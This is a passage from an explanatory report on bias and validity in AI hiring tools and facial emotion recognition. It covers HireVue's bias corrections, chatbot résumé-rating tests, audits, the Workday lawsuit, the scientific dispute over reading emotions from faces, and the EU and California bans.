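HireVue's older correction removes such inputs. In 2020, ORCAA reported that the company left out any input that was highly correlated with race, gender or age but not very predictive of the job-related outcome. Rottman and colleagues turned this into a repeatable procedure. They train a model, then calculate how much each input adds to the gap between groups' average scores and divide that by how much the input affects the predictions. They remove the 100 inputs with the highest ratios, retrain the model and repeat.

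For example, suppose one word adds 0.02 to the gap and has a predictive effect of 0.01, while another adds 0.03 and has an effect of 0.06. Their ratios of gap to predictive effect are 2 and 0.5. The procedure removes the first word, even though it adds less to the gap, because removing it weakens the model's predictions less.

Removing inputs is a blunt method because each one is either kept or dropped entirely. Training also still favours reproducing any group gap in the ratings, because doing so makes the model's predictions more accurate. When one input that hints at an applicant's group is removed, the model can give more weight to others that do the same.

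### Training with a penalty

The newer method, which HireVue calls multipenalty optimisation, changes that incentive. Training normally minimises prediction error, plus a term that keeps the weights small. The new method adds a third term:

total cost = prediction error + α × size of weights + β × group differences

Prediction error is the sum of (rating − score)² over all applicants with a rating. The size of the weights is the sum of their squares, and limiting it discourages the model from relying on chance patterns. This is a serious risk here, because there were more inputs than rated applicants. The last term is the sum, over all groups, of

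(group's average score − everyone's average score)²

Suppose three-quarters of applicants belong to a group with an average score of 2.4, and the rest to a group with an average of 2.0. The overall average is 2.3, and the squared differences between it and the group averages add up to 0.1² + 0.3², or 0.10. Halving the gap between the groups cuts this sum to a quarter, 0.025. Large gaps are therefore penalised much more heavily than small ones, and a small group's distance from the overall average counts as much as a large group's.

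The penalty weight, β, sets how much prediction error to accept in exchange for a smaller gap. When β is zero, the gap does not affect training. No value is correct in itself, so Rottman and colleagues recommend trying several and plotting the gap against prediction accuracy. Applicants without a job rating can still count towards the penalty, so the method reduces the gap among everyone who applied, not just those hired.

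The penalty acts on average scores, but two groups with the same average could have different shares of very high scores, so an employer that selects only a few people could still fail the four-fifths rule. The published version also treats race, sex and age separately. As with Meta's housing ads, this can hide a gap that affects people in a particular combination of groups, such as older Black women.

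### The cost in predictive accuracy

The tests that best predict job performance often produce the largest gaps between groups, with cognitive ability tests the usual example. Psychologists who study hiring call this conflict the diversity–validity dilemma.

Rottman and colleagues tested both corrections on recorded interviews with 32,989 people who had applied to one US organisation for school teaching jobs. Humans had judged the interviews at the time. The organisation hired 13,518 of the applicants and later rated them. The researchers trained their models on 70% of the applicants and tested them on the rest.

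In the table, a correlation of 0 between score and job rating would mean that the score predicted nothing, and 1 that it predicted perfectly. The gaps are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The last two columns show the estimated four-fifths ratio for Black applicants if the employer sets a cut-off that selects the top half, or the top tenth, of white applicants. The estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups.

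| Penalty weight (β) | Correlation with rating | Black–white gap | Gap between over-40s and under-40s | Ratio, top half | Ratio, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.617 | 0.515 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.412 | 0.301 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.240 | 0.168 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.488 | 0.071 | 0.047 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.482 | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the model narrowly passes the four-fifths rule if the employer selects half the white applicants, but clearly fails if the employer selects a tenth of them. A vendor therefore can't promise that a model complies without knowing where the employer will set the cut-off.

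The penalty reduces accuracy moderately. If ratings follow a bell curve too, then without the penalty an applicant in the top half of scores has about a 69% chance of being in the top half of ratings. With the strongest penalty the chance is about 66%, compared with 50% for an applicant chosen by lottery.

Removing inputs lowered the correlation more than the penalty did. With 4,000 inputs removed, the Black–white gap was 0.073 and the correlation was 0.418, while the penalty achieved nearly the same gap with a correlation of 0.488. Removal also reversed the small gap between men and women, from 0.065 in women's favour to 0.070 in men's.

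In HireVue's own study, the correlation fell each time the penalty rose, although the company's *Breaking new ground in bias mitigation* (2025) describes the penalty as "maintaining or improving predictive validity". Another approach is to change the training data. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that giving a model more examples of highly rated minority applicants reduced adverse impact a little but also made the model less accurate.

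The gaps in HireVue's study are uncertain because the company's software estimated each applicant's race, sex and age from their name and a still image from the video. Its reported accuracy for ethnicity was 87%. Rottman and colleagues acknowledge that errors in these estimates probably made the original gaps look smaller and the corrections less effective than they would have been with self-reported data.

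### Predicting a rating or measuring a trait

The study's label was a rating of how good an instructor seemed, based on a single question. That rating depends on the instructor's teaching, but also on who gives it, what they value and how difficult the class is. A model that predicts the rating well has learned which ways of speaking go with a favourable opinion. To show that a score measures a trait such as adaptability, a vendor would need evidence that the score rises with adaptability and not merely with fluency or charm.

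Whether the penalty makes scores fairer depends partly on why the groups' ratings differ. Black instructors were rated 0.44 standard deviations below white instructors, and instructors aged 40 or over were rated 0.33 below younger ones. If the raters were prejudiced, a model that ignores those gaps is closer to the truth than the ratings are. If the gaps reflect real differences in performance, the corrected model overpredicts performance for some groups and underpredicts it for others. With the strongest penalty, the model overpredicted Black instructors' ratings, relative to white instructors', by 0.42 standard deviations, nearly the whole gap.

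Rottman and colleagues say that whether to use their methods depends partly on where the gap in ratings comes from. You can't tell that from the ratings alone. Pupils' test results might help, but they can be very unreliable, as shown by the New York teacher whose scores swung from 6 to 96.

Even if the raters were prejudiced, the penalty would correct only the difference between groups. If the raters also overrated confident talkers of every race, the penalised model would still favour confident talkers within each group.

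In another case of population misalignment, the ratings cover only people who had already impressed a human interviewer, whereas in use the model would have to score everyone who applies.

### A lottery can pass a fairness test

An employer could satisfy many fairness tests by tossing a coin to decide on each applicant. The table shows the average result of these tosses for two invented groups with different numbers of people who could do the job.

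| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 40 | 20 |
| Selected | 50 | 50 |
| Able and selected | 20 | 10 |
| Not able but selected | 30 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 50% |

Selecting applicants by coin toss gives each group the same selection rate, so the four-fifths ratio is 1.0. Both error rates are also equal across groups. But the toss measures nothing about the applicants, and it rejects half the able people in each group.

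One comparison would reveal a difference, because 40% of those selected from group A can do the job, compared with 20% from group B. But this only reflects the groups' different base rates. If those were equal, the coin would pass that test too. A single round of tosses can also fail by chance, since with 100 applicants in each group, the ratio of selection rates would fall below 0.8 about one time in ten.

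In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster looked for a similar problem in real systems. He tested free versions of eight AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, as a hiring manager might use them. He wrote three fictitious résumés that differed in quality, and each chatbot rated them from 1 to 100 for a matching job. Webster changed only the name and email address on each résumé to suggest a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman, and compared the ratings with those for the same résumé with the name removed.

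The bias had no consistent direction. Gemini's faster version rated an underqualified applicant 8 to 24 points lower when the résumé had a name on it, whichever group the name suggested. Grok appeared close to neutral, giving two of the three résumés the same average rating with every name.

Webster then had the models score résumés for jobs they didn't match. For a human resources post, ChatGPT's faster version gave the human resources manager 83, a bank call centre manager 61 and a finance manager 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. In another test, he wrote two résumés for a finance director's job, both from service workers with no finance experience. One used financial terms nonsensically, for example by mentioning overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave that résumé 92 and the other 15.

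Grok was therefore responding strongly to vocabulary rather than choosing at random, but in these tests it largely failed to judge whether the experience suited the job. In an audit that only changed the names, it would have ranked among the fairest of the eight. Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality" and proposes testing every tool for competence as well as bias. He used a single prompt and three jobs to test general chatbots from mid-2025, which newer models have since replaced. His results are not evidence about HireVue or other specialist vendors, but anyone buying their products could run the same checks.

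### Do the scores predict job performance?

Vendors reply that they already test competence by checking whether scores predict job performance. The teaching study supports this, since even the most heavily penalised model predicted ratings much better than a lottery would.

The evidence for general-purpose assessments is weaker. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* tested scores that its researchers had designed for use across jobs and employers. In samples from five organisations, the scores' average correlation with job performance was 0.24. By the same bell-curve estimate, an applicant in the top half of scores would have about a 58% chance of being in the top half for performance. This may be useful to an employer that hires thousands of people, but a score is a weak guide to any one applicant's performance. The 0.24 correlation is uncorrected,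 and hiring studies often adjust such correlations upwards because performance is measured imperfectly and only for people who were hired.

The same study reports an average correlation of 0.66 between the software's scores and human raters' scores. When people retook the assessment, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.72. But scores for different competencies had an average correlation of 0.58, almost as high as the agreement with human raters. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this is weak discriminant validity. A score labelled "adaptability" may largely reflect the same general impression as one labelled "communication".

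Rottman and colleagues published their code and offer anonymised data on request, but the interview questions, the transcripts and the wording of the rating question remain private, so outsiders can check only part of this evidence. A correlation from one employer doesn't establish that another employer's custom model works.

Other vendors' products have had mixed results. Webster cites a study by Kassir and colleagues, who were affiliated with the commercial hiring platform they studied. It covered about 400,000 candidates and found a four-fifths ratio of 0.93 for Black compared with white candidates. He also cites an outside audit by Rhea and colleagues of two products that predict personality, Humantic AI and Crystal. The audit found that the products' results changed substantially with irrelevant details such as the résumé's file format.

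### ORCAA's audit

ORCAA, led by Cathy O'Neil, a critic of harmful algorithms, audited HireVue in April and May 2020. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer, an AI fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical job seekers, then reviewed documents on how the company builds and tests its models. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

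That conclusion covers only pre-built assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA did not examine custom assessments, which predict job performance, and said that the use it studied was not necessarily typical of HireVue's business. To check validity, ORCAA examined whether the software accurately predicted the scores that human reviewers or psychometric tests would give, and found that it did. The audit's scope did not include whether those scores measure adaptability or help an employer find good workers. ORCAA also accepted, without verification, HireVue's statement that it had made the promised improvements.

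The audit was still useful because it found that the share of videos HireVue set aside for human scoring differed between ethnic groups. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos overall because they contained too little speech. The main reason was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue confirmed that its training data included enough short answers and began scoring them with the algorithm, which closed the gap in human review rates. But ORCAA's published description doesn't include the effect on those candidates' chances. If the algorithm scores short answers more harshly than people did, the change could have reduced their chances.

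### The end of facial analysis

Some of HireVue's older models also used candidates' facial movements. The company announced on 12 January 2021 that it would stop. A year earlier, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

According to EPIC (2021), HireVue described the decision as a response to public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern". ORCAA records two more specific worries: that the analysis made candidates uncomfortable, and that the software would send people with head or face coverings to human review more often, with unknown effects on their chances. HireVue had begun dropping facial inputs before the audit, but it removed them from existing models only when each came up for its annual review.

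Lindsey Zuloaga of HireVue rejected the popular idea that the company was "just watching you talk" and inferring who you are, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, a report from SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff.

EPIC made the more basic objection that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias, and it questioned the claim that they could measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence". Scientists also dispute how much a face reveals about what someone feels. Dropping the video left most of EPIC's objection unanswered, because the company could make the same claims about scores based on speech. EPIC also warned that HireVue would continue to analyse intonation and behaviour.

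HireVue now says its assessments use only text, with no visual or audio inputs such as pauses. The teaching study's model also uses only text. Accents can still affect a text-only score if the transcription software makes more errors with some speakers than others. HireVue was still studying this when ORCAA published its account.

### New York's audit rule and the Workday case

New York City has required annual independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers must also tell candidates when they use such a tool. The audit has to report each group's selection rate and the ratios between those rates. With enough applicants, a tool that selected people at random would have ratios close to one, even though it couldn't identify the better candidates.

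Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The comptroller found that officials had misdirected complaints and checked published audits only superficially. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

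A ratio for a whole group also can't show whether a particular applicant was rejected unfairly. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring each person a second time, with race, sex, age and close stand-ins for them set to the values of the favoured group, and flagging any decision that changes. In tests on two public datasets, neither from hiring, reviewing 5% of decisions found 55% of the people harmed by bias. That figure overstates how well the method would work, because the tests used the same second score to define who was harmed. The method also misses any stand-in that the auditor has not identified.

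The main US court case concerns Workday, whose software helps employers compare applicants with job requirements. Derek Mobley says employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the court let claims under California law proceed. It reasoned that a company screening applicants on employers' behalf can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

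Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the group bringing age claims and to reject wider group claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue, and argues that its features differ and that each customer configures them its own way. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

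The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates. Workday has tested it for bias, but according to Law360, the judge ruled in mid-2026 that attorney–client privilege protects the results, so the applicants will have to make their case without them.

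## Emotion recognition from faces: equal accuracy on a disputed label

Emotion recognition software labels a picture of a face with an emotion, such as "happy" or "angry". Some employers have used it on recorded interviews, though the vendor HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2021. Some companies have developed it to look for threats in crowds. In a 2018 test, two commercial products gave Black athletes higher scores for negative emotions than white athletes. Developers can try to close such gaps with the corrections from the earlier cases. But psychologists dispute whether a face shows what someone feels, and Microsoft and the European Union responded by withdrawing or banning the technology instead of correcting it.

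### Where the labels come from

Most of these systems use categories from the US psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed that six emotions (happiness, surprise, anger, fear, disgust and sadness) have facial expressions shared across cultures. Ekman also helped devise a code for facial muscle movements. For example, raised cheeks and raised lip corners together count as a happy face.

*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) describes several ways developers have collected faces. For JAFFE, a dataset from 1998, researchers asked ten Japanese women to pose expressions and labelled each image with the expression they had requested. Later teams took clips from films, or searched the web for emotion words and had people label the results. AffectNet, one of the most widely used datasets, has about a million web images. Annotators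 labelled roughly 292,000 of them by hand, choosing from Ekman's six emotions, contempt and "neutral".

For each face, the model gives every category a probability, and training raises the probability of the label the annotators chose. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the annotators, who could not ask the people in the photographs how they felt. The best model that Khan and Stinson found for AffectNet matched the annotators' labels on 66% of images, and the best one for RAF-DB, a smaller set, matched them on 89%.

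Khan and Stinson judged that 41% of a sample of 761 web photographs from the two sets were also posed. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks were not raised, and otherwise looked for signs such as a familiar actor or a plain studio background. This method is rough because people can raise their cheeks on purpose. The share of posed images still matters because models do worse on spontaneous expressions than on posed ones.

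### Negative scores for smiling faces

Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) compared the scores that Face++ and Microsoft's Face API gave to photographs of professional basketball players. The photographs showed 400 players, according to Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias*. Rhue wrote in The Conversation that, on average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft's API rated them three times as contemptuous. Face++ still rated Black players angrier when Rhue compared players with similar smiles. Microsoft's API rated Black players more contemptuous when expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened.

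Ratios like these can make small scores sound large. Microsoft's product gave one smiling Black player a happiness score above 90% and a low contempt score, so a customer who looked only at the top label would have seen "happy". But a customer who ranked people by anger or contempt, as a system for spotting threats might, would have found more Black people near the top.

Khan and Stinson found a similar pattern in two research models, which they ran on a racially balanced set of faces. Among the faces that the models labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23% of the white faces, 33% of the Black faces and 38% of the Southeast Asian faces were smiling. Another 33% of the white faces and 51% of the Black faces were neutral. Khan and Stinson identified smiles by muscle movements, so the result does not depend on knowing what anyone felt.

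These shares depend on each group's mix of photographs because, like a false discovery rate, they are percentages of the negative labels, not of the smiling faces. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and 25% of other faces in every group. If 1,200 of one group's 2,000 photographs show smiles, 23% of its negative labels will be on smiling faces. If 1,500 of another group's 2,000 do, the figure will be 37.5%, even though the model's labeling rates are the same for both groups. Comparing how often each group's smiling faces receive a negative label would avoid this problem.

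### Corrections tried on research models

One likely cause of the gaps is that some groups are rare in the training data. *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023) estimated that 67% of the faces in AffectNet were European-American. Only 4% of the images that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin.

*Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) tested three corrections for a gap in accuracy between age groups: giving errors on some ages more weight in training, training the model to predict age as well as expression, and giving it age as an extra input. The corrections substantially reduced the bias against elderly people, but sometimes made the models worse for children and adults. The models still confused fear with surprise in children. The evidence for the improvement is narrow because only one of the available datasets included elderly people. *Faces of Fairness*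 (2025), which compared datasets and models, concluded that better model designs alone cannot remove the bias.

Both studies measure success by agreement with the labels. A correction can make a model agree with annotators equally often for every group, but unless the annotators were right, this doesn't help anyone learn what people feel.

### The 2019 review

The Association for Psychological Science asked five researchers, Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs, Stacy Marsella, Aleix Martinez and Seth Pollak, to examine whether faces reveal emotions. Their fields include psychology, neuroscience and computer science. They held different theoretical views, according to *AI ‘emotion recognition’ can’t be trusted*, a Verge article reposted by GotchaMobi. They spent two years on the question and reviewed more than 1,000 studies, the Press Herald reported.

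*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) sets four conditions for reading an emotion from a face. For a scowl to count as a sign of anger, people must usually scowl when angry (reliability) and rarely scowl otherwise (specificity). Both patterns must hold across situations and cultures (generalisability), and there must be good evidence that the people who scowl are angry (validity). "Reliability" here concerns how often angry people don't scowl, whereas Jacobs and Wallach used the word to mean getting the same result twice.

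Faces meet the first condition poorly. The review cites an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in an average of 19% of emotional events, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. In an interview quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*, Barrett said people scowl "less than 30 percent of the time when they're angry".

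Most studies did not report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion, so there is little evidence on specificity, and the available examples are discouraging. People scowl when they concentrate, and people who are not happy can still produce the smile that supposedly marks genuine happiness. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight smiled that way, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time.

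On generalisability, Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured people's spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies. When researchers showed people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks call fear, the islanders read it as a threat.

Validity is the hardest condition to test because nobody has an independent measure of emotion. Heart rate and similar signals do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another, so researchers rely on what participants report or assume that a particular event causes a particular feeling. The same problem weakens the 19% figure. If an experiment meant to frighten people only annoyed them, the lack of a fearful face is not evidence of how people express fear.

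Barrett and colleagues concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for anyone to infer an emotion from the face alone. In their view, the software detects facial movements rather than emotions.

### The case for a link between faces and feelings

Researchers in Ekman's tradition propose that each emotion has a typical expression, though some of its movements may be missing and people often hide or alter it to suit social rules. An employee who is furious with a manager, for example, may avoid scowling. On this view, when studies find few of the expected expressions, they show how often people control their faces, and the underlying link between emotion and expression may still be universal.

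They can also point to the laboratory studies, in which people made the expected face more often than chance would predict for every emotion except fear. When students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed emotions, their expressions for anger, fear and surprise had a good deal in common. Ekman surveyed emotion researchers in 2014, and 119 of the 149 who replied said there was compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice. He did not ask them how much expressions vary, which is the main point in dispute.

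Barrett and colleagues answer that poses show what people believe an emotion looks like, which differs from the faces people make during emotional events. Even trained actors do not all follow the standard expressions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent and distinctive faces.

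Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner published a reply alongside the review. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they argue that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body together, in ways that vary with culture and situation. They expect large-scale statistical modelling to show how much these signals reveal. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* takes an evolutionary view, in which fear and anger have facial expressions but jealousy and regret appear not to.

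Despite their dispute, neither side thinks that each emotion has a single facial expression, and both want research that accounts for context. Cowen and colleagues are more hopeful about future systems that combine several signals, but their argument gives little support to products that assign one of a few emotions to a single photograph.

### Measuring only what a face looks like

A vendor can avoid much of this dispute by claiming less. Khan and Stinson recommend presenting the software as a way to read the signals people deliberately send, following the psychologist Alan Fridlund, who sees expressions as tools for influencing others. A "happy" label then means the face would look happy to an observer. Annotators' impressions are a sensible label for that, as they are for perceived gender. Software that reads these signals could be useful in communication.

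But observers' answers depend on the options they get. Given a list of six emotions, most people in Western samples call a scowl "angry". When researchers told participants a story about a determined or puzzled person, they called the same scowl "determined" or "puzzled". The limited list makes annotators seem to agree more than they would if they chose their own words.

Many customers also want to know what a person feels, not just how their face looks. Someone watching a crowd for threats cares whether a person is angry. An employer would have little reason to pay for a report that an applicant looked bored to strangers unless the employer took this as a sign that the applicant was bored.

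### What perfect scowl detection would miss

Suppose a system detects scowls without error in two groups, and its operator uses it to find angry people. Suppose also that a quarter of angry people scowl, and that some people who aren't angry scowl because they are concentrating.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Angry | 100 | 100 |
| Angry and scowling | 25 | 25 |
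| Scowling but not angry | 90 | 45 |
| Scowls missed | 0 | 0 |
| Angry people missed | 75 | 75 |
| False positive rate for anger | 10% | 5% |
| Flags that are right | 22% | 36% |

An audit of scowl detection would report perfect accuracy for both groups, even though the system misses the three-quarters of angry people in each group who don't scowl. If 30% of angry people scowl, which is Barrett's upper figure, the system would still miss 70 of every 100. As with the health-care score, better training would not help the system identify the people it misses.

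Equal accuracy on scowls also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If people in group A who are not angry scowl twice as often as those in group B, the system will wrongly label them as angry twice as often. Whether real groups differ like this is largely unknown, because few studies record how often people scowl when they are not angry.

### Stereotypes in the labels

The labels may favour some groups even as a record of how faces look. *The effects of race, gender, and alcohol cues on anger perception* cites experiments in which people identified anger more readily in Black faces than in white ones, and more often saw anger in Black people who were not angry. If annotators share this tendency, the model will learn it from their labels.

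An audit that uses the same labels will not detect the annotators' stereotyping. Suppose annotators see 1,000 neutral Black faces and 1,000 neutral white faces, and call 100 of the Black faces and 50 of the white faces angry. Measured against those labels, a model that copies them exactly has no errors in either group. A fairer model that calls 50 faces angry in each group will appear to miss 50 angry Black people. If the developer trains the model to close this gap, it will learn the stereotype again.

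It is less clear how far this has happened in the datasets that developers use. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) compared how often annotators chose "happy" for different racial groups in several collections of everyday photographs. Some differences were statistically significant, but no group was consistently more or less likely to get the label. This is evidence against a uniform bias in "happy" labels, but not in "angry" labels, where the experiments found the stereotype. Khan and Stinson wanted to test the annotations for bias against people with dark skin, but their samples included too few dark-skinned people.

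Using another classifier to check the photographs does not solve the problem. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examined a huge collection of web images with two models and found that men were overrepresented among the faces labeled "angry" and women among those labeled "happy". The web may contain more pictures of angry men, or the models may have learned to label men as angry. The links between emotion and race were weak and differed between the models, so at least some of them depend on the choice of model.

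*Faces of Fairness* suggests "soft" labels, which keep the annotators' disagreement. If six of ten people call a face angry and four call it neutral, the model trains on 60% angry and 40% neutral instead of just "angry". Soft labels represent ambiguous faces better, but they cannot remove a stereotype that most annotators share. A better way to check for such a stereotype is to show annotators faces from different groups with the same muscle movements and see whether the labels differ.

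### Microsoft's withdrawal

When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, Microsoft's website described its emotion categories as "understood to be cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Microsoft retired its emotion recognition feature in 2022, along with its gender labels. According to Engadget's *Microsoft will phase out facial recognition AI that could detect emotions*, the company cited privacy, discrimination, the lack of agreement on what emotions are, and the lack of any general link between expressions and feelings. Reducing the gap between results for Black and white faces would not have resolved the last two concerns.

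The withdrawal was narrower than some headlines suggested. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, written by researchers who study the technology, notes that Microsoft's wording referred to "open-ended API access", meaning a service that any developer could build into a product. That wording did not rule out all use of emotion recognition by Microsoft itself.

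### The European ban

The EU went further with its AI Act, which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission approved non-binding guidelines two days later (Marassi, 2025, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*).

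The Act's stated reasons for the ban include limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified. They also include the systems' potential to be intrusive and lead to discrimination. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the main reason is the imbalance of power, since workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. This explains why the ban does not extend to other settings, where the science is no better. The law firm CMS notes that a call centre may still analyse its customers' voices for emotion. The Act classes such permitted systems as high-risk and subjects them to other obligations.

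The guidelines define the workplace broadly, to include hiring, and the exceptions narrowly. A safety use must protect life or health, not property, and the medical exception does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so an employer may use a system that detects when a driver is getting tired. The scientific objections also apply to the exceptions, because inferring emotion from a face is no easier in a clinic than in an office.

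The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as facial images or voices. A tool that judged an applicant's mood from an interview transcript would fall outside it. Software that detects a smile is also legal, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. The Act thus separates movements from feelings, much as Barrett and colleagues do, but a vendor could sell a "smile score" and leave the inference to the employer. It is unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer intentions, such as a plan to resign, or systems in which emotion recognition is only a secondary feature.

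An earlier case suggests how regulators may approach the ban. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the EU's general data protection law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees from their voices. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and stressed that employees were in a vulnerable position. Regulators could therefore act against such systems before the ban, but they had to weigh each use separately.

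California's legislature passed a similar ban in August 2026. *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the bill bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer or predict workers' emotions, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. The bill's definition of surveillance includes communications, so it appears to cover emotions inferred from text, which the EU ban does not. Santiago described the bill as unsigned on 2 October, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *欧盟拟立法限制AI处理员工脑数据，防范职场脑力监控* (2026) that it became law on 30 September and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
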